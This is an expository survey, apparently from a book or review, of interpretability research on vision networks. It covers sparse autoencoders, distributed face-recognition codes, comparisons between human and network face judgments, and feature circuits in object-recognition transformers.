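Single units can be hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, such as wheels and stripes. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions. The overlap causes little confusion because most of these properties are absent from any given picture.

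A network's features don't always line up with its units. For example, a layer with two units could have three features, where a wheel adds (0.87, 0.5) to the activity, stripes add (−0.87, 0.5) and feathers add (0, −1). Drawn as arrows in a plane, the three features are at equal angles to each other. A wheel and stripes each raise the second unit by 0.5, so a researcher who looked at the images that activate that unit most would find cars and zebras.

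### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions without being told what they are. It has an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder. In the form that Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

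The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the activity $h$ into a longer list $z$ with one number per learned feature, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are constants that training adjusts. The rule $\sigma$ sets most of the list to zero. The decoder adds up the features that remain, each as a multiple of its own direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The result $\hat{h}$ should be close to the original activity, so training minimises

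$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, S(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction loss and $S(z)$ is a penalty for using many features. In the oldest version, $\sigma$ is ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the values in $z$. A popular newer version, TopK, simply keeps the $K$ largest values and can do without the penalty.

For the layer with two units, the three arrows can serve as both encoder and decoder, with ReLU and all constants set to zero. A zebra with stripes of strength 2 gives the activity (−1.73, 1). The encoder multiplies this by each arrow and gets −1 for wheel, 2 for stripes and −1 for feathers. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns twice the stripes arrow, which is (−1.73, 1) again. The reconstruction loss is zero and only "stripes" is active.

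A striped bird, with stripes of strength 2 and feathers of strength 1, gives (−1.73, 0). The encoder computes −1.5, 1.5 and 0. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the stripes and misses the feathers, and the reconstruction loss is 0.75. With only two units, this simple encoder cannot handle two features at once. Real layers have room for thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, so they can hold more features at a time, but the method still works only when few are active together.

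In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained autoencoders on CLIP's tokens. The autoencoders had 32 times as many features as units, with an average of 30 features active per token. Some features never became active during training, so they gave these dead features the extra task of reconstructing whatever the active ones missed.

Nothing in an autoencoder's loss refers to human concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. If every cow in the training pictures stood on grass, a single feature for cow-on-grass would reconstruct the activity as well as two separate features, and more sparsely. The autoencoder may therefore fail to separate the cow from the grass when someone most wants to know which one the network uses.

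### Do the learned features match human concepts?

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared learned features with people's labels for pictures. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. The pictures came from two collections, one of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as a striped breast, and one of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

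For each attribute, a program looked for the feature that was active in most of the pictures with the attribute and in few of the others. Klotz and colleagues measured each match with the F1 score, which combines these two requirements and runs from 0 to 1. The program could then add features to cover the pictures the first had missed. Because a large autoencoder will match some labels by luck, the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained one. Small groups of features consistently scored higher than single features. For one type of autoencoder on the everyday scenes, groups scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline with 256 features and 0.40 above it with 2,048.

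No autoencoder performed nearly as well as linear probes trained on the same labels, so the embeddings contained information that the autoencoders had not sorted into separate features. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) likewise reports that autoencoder features do not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks. A probe is therefore often the better choice when a researcher already suspects a cue, while an autoencoder is more useful for finding cues that nobody has thought of.

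A feature that matches a label may be responding to a correlated property instead. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute in a picture, for example by giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street scene. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes, then checked whether features matched to an added attribute switched on and those matched to a removed one switched off. For TopK autoencoders on the birds, matches with the labels improved as the number of features increased to 2,048, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matches evidently depended on something other than the attribute.

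The edits also affected features matched to attributes that nobody had edited. On average, these features switched on or off in 21 percent of cases for the birds and 12 percent for the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it is a noticeable error rate for a user who reads one feature as a sign of one property. Some of the errors may come from the generator, since reviewers in a blind check rejected 10.7 percent of 150 bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed.

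### A test of the linear representation hypothesis

The case for sparse autoencoders depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network's activity is a sum of many nearly perpendicular directions, each matching a concept that people understand. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that satisfy the mathematical part of this hypothesis also find directions that people understand. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on the patch tokens of DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, using three collections of pictures, for a total of 27 combinations.

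The autointerpretability score, which comes from research on language models, measures how interpretable a feature is. A program divides each picture into 16 cells and describes every cell in words. A language model receives these descriptions for five pictures that strongly activate a feature, together with the feature's value in each cell, and writes an explanation such as "branches". It then receives descriptions of ten other pictures, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random, and uses the explanation to predict the feature's value in each cell. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, so a useless explanation scores about 0 and perfect predictions score 1.

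The autoencoders reconstructed between 89 and 99 percent of the variance in the activity, but their average interpretability scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. A TopK autoencoder that reconstructed 95 percent of the variance had the lowest score. Most of the usual quality measures were only weakly related to one another or to the interpretability score. The hypothesis also predicts that sparse codes go with directions that overlap little, but the autoencoders with sparser codes had directions that overlapped more.

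These results show that good reconstruction is no evidence that features are understandable. They are weaker evidence that the features are poor, since a verbal description of a cell may leave out the texture that a feature responds to, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers compared the language model's scores with those of 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62, but this is based on only two features and 14 pictures, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. When they shuffled the descriptions, the score fell to about zero, so the measure at least depends on what the pictures show.

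### Switching a feature off or up

An intervention changes a feature inside the network and leaves the picture alone. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, write it as

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k$$

where $z_k$ is the value of feature $k$ and $w_k$ its direction in the decoder. With $\gamma = 0$ the feature is off, with $\gamma = 2$ it is twice as strong, and with $\gamma = 1$ nothing changes. The formula adds only the change to the original activity. If one passed the whole reconstruction $\hat{h}$ on to the next layer instead, the autoencoder's errors would affect the output as well, and the effect of the feature would be hard to tell apart from them.

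Suppose that a researcher labels a feature "grass" because the images that activate it most show meadows, and that switching it off lowers the average output for "cow" from 0.92 to 0.70 on pictures of cows in meadows but leaves it at 0.85 on pictures of cows on a beach. This is evidence that the network uses the feature to recognise cows where there is grass. If the output for "bus" on city streets drops by the same amount, the feature has another role that the label omits. The researcher would have chosen the same label in either case, and even if the rest of the network did not use the feature, because the label only describes which pictures produce high values.

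Removing almost anything from a network may do some damage, so a drop in the output means little without a comparison. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked autoencoder features both by how much a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Switching off features that ranked high on both counts changed the output much more often than switching off the same number of features that only the probe relied on, or of random features. The paper also checked that the output stayed coherent, so the change was not a sign of general damage.

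Researchers must also decide what to put in place of the activity they remove, just as they must choose what to fill the gap with when they cover part of a picture. Setting the activity to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how models read diagrams, instead used the average activity over the whole collection, which is typical of the layer but carries no information about the particular picture.

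A change in the output doesn't show what a feature looks like, so Gu and colleagues fed the altered activity to a network that turns activity back into pictures. The images that activated one feature most suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented a certain pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail in the picture white and left the rest mostly unchanged.

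To measure whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features and gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about each. The model then had to tell which of two new photographs, similar overall, activated the feature more strongly. Guessing would give 50 percent. For features of the DINOv3 network, its accuracy was as follows:

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
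|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, with intervention pictures | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The intervention pictures improved the result in seven of eight settings (four of the eight used SigLIP 2), but by less than two points each time. Adding ordinary pictures in which the feature was weak helped more. The selection left out every feature with more than 20 percent of its activation in the background, including many that would reveal a shortcut.

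Control over the features was also imperfect. When Gu and colleagues ran the altered pictures through the network again, features of single patches had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4 percent of cases. The figure was 87.0 percent for features of the CLS token, which they altered through combinations of patch features. The network that generates the pictures may have caused some of the failures, but until someone separates those failures from the rest, one such picture is a weak basis for naming a feature.

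### Labels that fit only the top images

The table shows how much a label based on top images can miss. Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched the label "sports ball", but all four of its top images were about tennis, and one contained no ball. Another feature matched "orange upperparts", but in three of its four top images the orange was on the bird's underside. A user who trusted these labels would misjudge how the first feature responds to a football and how the second responds to a bird with an orange belly.

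Ro and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in features labelled "dog", which may respond to a patch of fur or to the whole animal. To distinguish the two, they crop a picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compare where the feature is active in the area both crops share. A feature that depends on the contents of a patch moves with them, while one that depends on the wider picture is often active somewhere else, even though the shared pixels are identical.

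Plausible labels are also easy to produce. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights still produced features that a program could explain plausibly. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with some saliency maps, which looked convincing even when the network had learned nothing.

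### Features that differ between training runs

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random start. When they paired the directions from two runs to make the matches as close as possible, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical features. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no real counterpart in another, where the closest direction had a similarity of 0.58.

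Most of the other measurements come from language models and vary with the settings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 percent of the features in a 131,000-feature autoencoder were shared between training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56 percent with 128, and almost none with 256.

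Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but few features were near this average, since many reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing features from the smaller group did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

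Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same part of the space of activity in every run, so they were not pure noise. The autoencoders seem to have described that part of the space using different directions. If so, the individual feature is partly an accident of training. A careful auditor would train several autoencoders and report only features that recur. Fel and colleagues reduce the variation in another way, by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of activity from real pictures, or close to one.

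### The part left unexplained

Every autoencoder also leaves out some of the network's activity. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this loss by replacing a CLIP network's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the network on it. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.8 to 67.5 percent. Average accuracy on six specialised image collections, with subjects such as flowers and aircraft, fell from 71.1 to 69.5 percent.

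An average drop of one or two points can hide a much larger drop on a few pictures. An autoencoder reduces its reconstruction loss mainly by capturing what varies most across the training pictures, and a rare cue adds little to that loss even if it decides the answer when it occurs. Klotz and colleagues saw this with purple underparts, which few of their birds have. None of the four top images for the matched features showed any. A network may therefore still be using a cue even if a search through an autoencoder's features finds no sign of it.

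Qin and colleagues avoid the reconstruction by training CLIP itself to produce a sparse embedding. They lengthened the embedding to 55,296 numbers and set negative values to zero. After training on 2.2 billion pictures with text, only 0.66 percent of the numbers were active for a typical input. The sparse network's accuracy on ImageNet was 77.1 percent, against 78.0 for an ordinary CLIP network of the same size, but its average over six general collections was slightly higher, at 75.6 against 75.1. It was worse at finding the right picture for a caption (43.7 percent against 45.5). The network uses the sparse numbers directly to compare pictures with text, so they leave out no part of the embedding. But the method requires training a new network from the start, so it can't be used to examine an existing one.

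## What does a face recognition network store about a face?

A face recognition network is trained only to tell people apart, but it also keeps a good deal of information about camera angle and lighting, even though both make that task harder. *Face Recognition by Humans and Machines* (O'Toole and Castillo, 2021) reviews research on such networks and concludes that their embeddings retain information about the face, including demographics, appearance and expression, and about the picture, such as the viewpoint.

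### What remains in the embedding

In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) tested under controlled conditions whether a network's face embeddings contain information about gender, lighting and viewpoint as well as identity. The network had 101 layers and was trained on about 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. The researchers rendered laser scans of 140 heads at five angles, from the front to 60 degrees to the side, and under two kinds of light. They then used simple linear methods to predict gender, lighting and viewpoint from the 512-number embeddings. The predictions were correct for gender in 98.2 percent of images and for lighting in 95.2 percent, and the average error for viewpoint was 6.3 degrees. The same embeddings also distinguished the 140 people almost perfectly.

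To see how one embedding, a list of numbers, can store several kinds of information about a face, Hill and colleagues drew a map that places similar embeddings near each other. It had two main regions, one for men and one for women, and within each region the pictures of each person formed a cluster. Each cluster split in two by lighting, and within each half the pictures lay in order of viewpoint. The network recognises a person from a new angle because changing the angle moves the embedding less than changing the person does.

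A change in angle or light still shifts the network's representation of a face, so two pictures of the same person scored noticeably lower when the angle or light differed. For pictures of different people, these effects were faint if the faces were distinctive. Hill and colleagues then blended each face with the average of all faces. When only a quarter or half of what distinguished a face from the average remained, pictures began to cluster by gender, angle and light instead of by person. Few real faces are that close to average, and the test used rendered heads. But if real photographs behave the same way, two strangers with unremarkable faces will get a somewhat higher similarity score when photographed from a similar angle in similar light.

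Results from ordinary photographs are more mixed. *Beyond Identity* (2020) tried to predict many attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings. Gender, age, hair colour, beards and accessories were often easy to predict, but lighting and blur were not. Hill and colleagues may have found lighting easier to predict because they had only two kinds to tell apart, while lighting in photographs from the internet varies much more. ArcFace embeddings also gave clearly weaker predictions than FaceNet's, so how much a network retains depends on its training.

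The networks also store facial expression, in the same list of numbers as identity. The review *The State of Modeling Face Processing in Humans with Deep Learning* (2025) calls this surprising, because psychological models of face perception separate what is stable in a face, such as its identity, from what changes, such as a smile.

### A code that every unit shares

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, tested whether different units of the embedding store identity, gender and camera angle. They used a network of the same design, trained on the same photographs, to compute embeddings for 22,248 pictures of 3,531 people. They then kept only a random selection of the 512 units and checked how accurately they could still determine all three.

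The measure of recognition was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random pair of pictures of one person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair showing two people. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was almost 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two. It made little difference which units remained. Removing units harmed gender classification more. Accuracy was 91.1 percent with all the units and fell steadily as units were removed. Viewpoint estimates suffered most, with an average error of 7.35 degrees with all the units but no better than chance with 32.

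Researchers call this pattern a distributed code. Every unit holds a different part of the information about who is in the picture, and recognition comes from the combination. The values of most pairs of units were nearly uncorrelated, so the units were not copies of each other. On average, the person's identity accounted for 69 percent of the variation in a unit's value. Part of that figure is an artefact, because with about six pictures per person, a unit filled with random numbers would reach about 16 percent. Gender accounted for less than half a percent of the variation and viewpoint for even less, yet the values of 72 percent of the units differed measurably between men and women, and those of 55 percent differed between viewpoints.

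An AUC of 0.95 would be far too low for police searches. It means that one time in twenty, a pair of pictures of two strangers scores higher than a pair of pictures of the same person, whereas a search of millions of images needs a false match rate far below one in a million. The result concerns how the network stores identity and doesn't mean that 16 numbers are enough for such a search.

An example with two units shows how several properties can share the same numbers. Let $p$ be a property that helps to identify a person, let $v$ be the viewpoint, and suppose that training has produced the units

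$$u_1 = 0.8p - 0.6v, \qquad u_2 = 0.6p + 0.8v$$

A person with $p = 1$ gives (0.8, 0.6) from the front, where $v = 0$, and (0.5, 1.0) with the head turned to $v = 0.5$. Both units have changed, so neither represents the person or the angle by itself. But the sum $0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2$ equals $p = 1$ for both pictures, and $-0.6u_1 + 0.8u_2$ recovers the viewpoint. Each property is a separate direction that runs across both units. Cosine similarity uses the units as they are, so it is 0.89 for the two pictures instead of 1.

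Parde and colleagues found something similar on a large scale. They described the embeddings by the directions along which the embeddings vary, ranked from most variation to least, instead of by units. Roughly the first 150 directions mainly held information about identity, the next 50 about gender, and those after about the 200th about viewpoint. Each unit held information about all three.

The mathematics of training explains why. If $R$ is a rotation that turns every embedding in the same way, then

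$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb) = a \cdot b$$

and every similarity score stays the same. The same holds for a loss such as ArcFace's if the centres turn along with the embeddings, since the loss depends only on the angles between them. One can therefore rotate a finished network's embeddings in endlessly many ways without making it any better or worse. In almost all of these versions, no unit corresponds to the nose or to anything else with a name, and nothing in the loss steers training towards the exceptions.

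Earlier work had suggested that the overall pattern in a network's face code matters more than the exact values. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) replaced every number in the code with on or off, and accuracy at comparing pairs of faces dropped by one percentage point or less.

### Single units that detect glasses

Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, report a result that appears to contradict this. They trained six versions of a 50-layer network to identify people, each from a different random start. They then used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, to find the unit that best predicted each attribute. The best unit for telling men from women was 96.2 percent accurate, the best for detecting glasses was 96.1 percent accurate, and the best for detecting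 hats was 96.3 percent accurate. A network they trained specifically on the attributes reached 98.2, 99.5 and 98.9 percent.

Most of the contradiction comes from the studies examining different layers. Diniz and Schwartz chose the best unit from any layer, and a single layer can have more than 800,000 units. Parde and colleagues examined only the 512 units of the final embedding. In the last layers of Diniz and Schwartz's networks, the eight best units also did much worse than the whole layer on most attributes. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that the information has spread over many units by then. A network can therefore have individual units that detect nameable attributes in its middle layers, even if it spreads that information over many units by the final layer.

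The accuracies for hats and glasses are also less impressive than they look. Diniz and Schwartz fitted their predictors on a balanced set of pictures but measured the final accuracies on CelebA's own test set, where hats and glasses are uncommon. If one picture in twenty shows a hat, a program that always answers "no hat" is right 95 percent of the time. The result for gender is more convincing because both answers are common. Accuracy was low for many other attributes. The best unit for an oval face reached 60.3 percent and the best for a necklace 54.7 percent, and the average over all 40 attributes was 77.4 percent.

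Some of the units that detected glasses best had their lowest values when glasses were present, so a researcher who labeled those units by looking only at their top images would have seen faces without glasses. Accuracy for blur, pale skin and the pose of the mouth fell in the deeper layers, so the network does lose some of what varies between pictures of one person.

Diniz and Schwartz infer that hats and glasses are relevant to the network's decisions, since celebrities tend to wear the same things from one picture to the next. That is plausible, but reading an attribute from a layer doesn't show that the network uses it. Huang and Chang's counting network, for example, held information in places where changing it had no effect on the answer.

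### Why "the network matched the nose" is rarely true

A distributed code makes it unreliable to explain a match by a single feature. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a system reports a match when two pictures have a similarity score above 0.40, and a pair scores 0.46. Hiding the nose in both pictures lowers the score to 0.37, hiding only the eyes lowers it to 0.35, and hiding only the mouth lowers it to 0.38. The system would report no match in any of these cases, so the nose, eyes and mouth were all necessary. "The network matched the nose" would be a fair account only if hiding the nose removed the match and hiding anything else left the score about the same.

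The embedding does not support such a statement any better, since a different nose changes many of its 512 numbers at once. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) found that two face networks with quite different designs responded to changes in both the features and their arrangement. Moving the same nose a little lower on the face would therefore also change the embedding.

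We can truthfully make only a narrower claim than "the noses matched", for example that the score would have fallen below the threshold without the nose. A reviewer who is told that the noses matched may compare them, find them alike and count this as a second reason to accept the match, although the network never compared the noses separately.

### Features that matter more than others

O'Toole and Castillo go further and argue that such codes cannot be understood in terms of interpretable features. Experiments from Tel Aviv University suggest that this is too strong. Naphtali Abudarham and Galit Yovel asked people to compare faces in which they had replaced particular features, and found that some replacements made a face look like a different person while others hardly mattered. The features that changed a face's identity, which they call critical features, include the thickness of the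 lips and eyebrows and the shape and colour of the eyes. The distance between the eyes and the size of the mouth are non-critical. People's sensitivity to the critical features stays the same when the head turns, which would make these features useful for recognising someone from a new angle.

*Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms* (Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel, 2021) reported that networks trained to identify faces are sensitive to the same features. This sensitivity appeared in the higher layers of a network trained on faces but not in one trained on objects, so it does not come simply from how such networks process any picture.

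*Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features* (Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues, 2025) then investigated what experience a network needs. The researchers trained one standard design, VGG-16, on 64 selections of photographs, which ranged from 2 to 1,000 people and from 1 to 300 pictures per person. For selections with up to 100 people, they trained 30 networks per selection and averaged the results.

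The researchers tested the networks on 25 new faces. Each face had an ordinary second photograph and two edited versions, one with different critical features and one with different non-critical features. The two kinds of edit changed the raw pixels by about the same amount. But in the embeddings of a network trained on the full collection of more than 8,000 people, the critical edits moved a face much further than the non-critical edits did. The distance produced by the critical edits was statistically indistinguishable from the distance between two different people.

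Networks with little training showed no such preference. It grew with both the number of people in the training set and the number of pictures of each, and so did accuracy at comparing faces. Accuracy never exceeded 75 percent (guessing gives 50 percent) with fewer than ten people, even with 300 pictures of each, or with fewer than five pictures per person, even with 1,000 people. A network needs different people to learn what distinguishes faces, and different pictures of each person to learn how one person's face can vary. With 500 or 1,000 people, ten pictures of each were enough for the network to treat a change of angle as a smaller difference than a change of person.

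Across the 64 selections, sensitivity to critical features explained 89 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 30 percent for non-critical features. Rosemblaum and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate recognition depends on similar features. The correlation is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because two abilities that both improve with training will correlate even if neither depends on the other. The direct comparison of edits is better evidence, since the researchers changed the features themselves. But it covers 25 faces and an old network design, and it doesn't show how much each feature contributes because the researchers changed several together.

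The critical features are properties of the face that, when changed, have a large effect on the embedding. This is compatible with a distributed code because the effect can extend over all 512 units. Rosemblaum and colleagues write that it is still unknown which features recognition algorithms use. An examiner could reasonably expect different eyebrows to lower a score more than a wider mouth would, but could not conclude that a particular match came from the eyebrows.

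### Sparse autoencoders for faces

Sparse autoencoders are an obvious tool for finding nameable properties, since these properties can be directions across many units. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) say their paper, *FaceMINT*, is the first study to use sparse autoencoders on face recognition. FaceMINT is a free software library, which they demonstrate on two recent networks, the convolutional AdaFace and the transformer SwinFace. Their autoencoders rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few features out of 65,536.

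They could not inspect that many features by hand, so they drew 200 from each autoencoder. They chose only features that were active for between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 of the pictures in Glint360K, a very large collection. Rarer features had too few pictures to reveal a pattern, and more common ones had too many. They also rejected features that responded only to pictures of one particular person. The existence of such features fits Parde and colleagues' finding that identity dominates the embedding, but they don't show which properties of a face the network detects.

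Two examiners then separately looked at up to 256 of the pictures that most activated each feature. A feature counted as interpretable if both gave it the same meaning. Labels in the paper include "thick glasses" and "infants". To check a label, Rot and colleagues generated a picture that activates the feature as strongly as possible. The clearest results came from a method that favours natural-looking images. For the last layers, it produced recognisable faces, and Rot and colleagues give a big nose and a small mouth as examples of the properties these layers capture. Early layers responded to edges and repeating patterns.

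Agreement between two examiners shows that a label fits the top pictures, but the label can still be wrong, as it was for the features "sports ball" and "orange upperparts". Rot and colleagues therefore designed two more tests. In the first, they remove the property from a picture, for example by taking the thick glasses off a face, and check whether the feature switches off while the others stay the same. In the second, they run separate programs that estimate age, gender or race on the pictures with the highest and lowest values for the feature. High values for a feature labelled "infants", for example, should go with estimated ages below two.

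The first test also measures how similar the embeddings are before and after the edit, which is more informative about the network's decisions than the change in the glasses feature. If the feature drops to zero but the similarity stays high, the network records the glasses without depending on them much for that face. If the similarity drops sharply, the glasses are a large part of what the network uses to identify the person.

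AdaFace and SwinFace also provide a check on the older results. The figures from Hill and colleagues and from Parde and colleagues describe a network from 2018 and should not be applied to a current system, particularly as ArcFace and FaceNet already differed in how much they retained. The general finding has held up better, since FaceMINT finds nameable properties such as glasses in newer embeddings, and in Rosemblaum and colleagues' fully trained network, pictures of one person were still further apart the more the head had turned.

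### Do people and networks judge faces alike?

Identical twins offer a demanding comparison, because most of the obvious differences between two people are absent. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* (2023), Parde, Strehle and colleagues showed 87 students pairs of faces and asked them to rate on a five-point scale whether the two pictures showed the same person. There were 120 pairs, a third of them of one person, a third of identical twins and a third of unrelated people of the same gender and race and a similar age. The researchers cropped the pictures so that little hair was visible. One picture was always from the front, and the angle of the other varied between three groups of 29 students. These are the students' average AUCs:

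| Second picture | Unrelated people | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|
| From the front | 0.969 | 0.874 |
| Turned 45 degrees | 0.933 | 0.691 |
| Turned 90 degrees | 0.869 | 0.652 |

The researchers gave the same cropped pictures to a 101-layer network. It reached an AUC of 1.0 for unrelated people and 0.96 for twins. It also did worse when the angles differed more, but it equalled or beat every student in all but one condition. The students' scores varied widely, and some matched the network's. Trained examiners, who did not take part, would probably have done better than the students.

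The embedding holds enough information to separate twins, but a system with an ordinary threshold doesn't use it. This is why the result is consistent with a test by NIST in which no algorithm could tell twins apart. NIST set the threshold so that one comparison in 10,000 between different people gives a false match, then counted how many pairs of twins scored above it. An AUC doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. If pictures of one person score about 0.80, twins score about 0.65 and the threshold is 0.40 (again invented numbers), the AUC is nearly perfect but the system still accepts every twin.

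Parde, Strehle and colleagues also compared the answers pair by pair. In six of nine combinations of pair type and angle, pairs that the students rated as more alike also tended to get higher scores from the network, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.63. In the other three, there was little or no relationship, and the researchers could not explain why. As with Daube and colleagues' ratings, this agreement doesn't show that people and the network rely on the same features.

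Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial systems, all of which did better than typical people on standard face-matching tests. When they altered one picture in a pair so that the person appeared to be of a different sex or race, the systems still reported matches that people would reject, and the most accurate systems did so most often. This makes sense if gender is present in an embedding but contributes little to the similarity score, as gender's small share of the variation in Parde and colleagues' units suggests. A human reviewer can therefore see at a glance that some matches are wrong. On unaltered pictures, however, people and systems tended to find the same pairs difficult, so a reviewer is likely to struggle with the lookalikes that a system gets wrong.

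People also handle unusual pictures better than networks do. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, found this with photographic negatives and with faces reduced to pure black and white.

How closely a network resembles people depends partly on its training. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (2021) took a network that had learned to name objects and retrained it to tell men from women. The network was right 89.3 percent of the time, but the parts of the image that affected its answers were practically uncorrelated with those that affected people's (−0.04). A network first trained to identify individuals relied on information much more like the information people used.

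*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (2024) describes networks trained on face recognition as a good match for human behaviour but a poor one for recorded brain activity. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* (2019) did find a match with groups of neurons that respond to faces. The match held when the researchers changed the background and colours of the pictures given to the network, but it weakened when they gave the network different-looking pictures of the same people. It therefore seems to depend more on how a face looks in a particular picture than on whose face it is. However, the researchers had no brain recordings for the changed pictures, and they note that the brain's code might stay the same across such changes even though the network's does not.

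## What do networks use to recognise objects?

A face network tells members of one category apart, whereas an object network has to give the same name to things that look different, such as a green apple in a bowl and a green apple on a tree. The usual account is that early layers detect edges and textures, later layers combine these into parts, and the last layers combine the parts into whole objects. Recent work on transformers broadly supports this order but doesn't settle which of an object's properties determine the name the network gives it. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether networks rely mainly on texture or shape.

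### An apple, layer by layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled photographs. The researchers labelled about 6,600 of the features by hand, then followed a picture of a Granny Smith apple through the third network.

In the early layers, most features respond to something inside a single patch, such as a colour or a line. One responds to an L-shaped corner, but only if the whole corner lies within one patch. Others respond to curves at a particular angle, or to a particular row or column of the picture. By layer 5 (counting from 0), one feature responds to the foreheads of animals that look quite different. Later layers have more features for whole objects. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, since some responded to things like the gap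 between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

To find out which features lead to a particular answer, the researchers used the way a transformer passes information on. Each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which the next layer reads. The residual replacement model describes this total at every layer as a set of autoencoder features, plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder misses. It then estimates how much an earlier feature $u$ contributes to the answer through a later feature $d$:

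$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the score for the class minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over many pictures. Suppose (with invented numbers) that "green" has a value of 3 in this picture and a median of 0, that each unit of "green" adds 0.5 to "Granny Smith", and that each unit of "Granny Smith" adds 2 to the class score. The contribution is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. A program selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that contribute most to them, and so on back to the start of the network. Researchers call this chain a circuit.

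With three features per layer, the apple's circuit is easy to follow. Layers 0 to 5 mainly contribute features for green. Detectors of round shapes appear in layer 6, and detectors of round fruit by layer 8. A feature that responds only to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and dominates the decision in the final layer.

This example is one picture of one class, so a test on 1,500 photographs provides more important evidence. The selected features accounted for 94 percent of the class score in the network trained on labels, 85 percent in DINOv2 and 82 percent in CLIP, compared with 27 to 30 percent for randomly selected features. These figures are averages over circuits of different sizes, and a circuit with only three features per layer may account for much less. The evidence for the links between features is weaker. Switching off a circuit's features in one layer reduced its later features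 by about 54 percent, but doing the same in random circuits reduced them by 31 to 36 percent.

Switching off these features provides further evidence that the network uses them. In the circuit for a freight car, one of the important features responded to graffiti. The researchers switched off one such misleading feature in each of seven classes and tested how well the network could tell pictures of the object from pictures showing only the misleading cue. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent.

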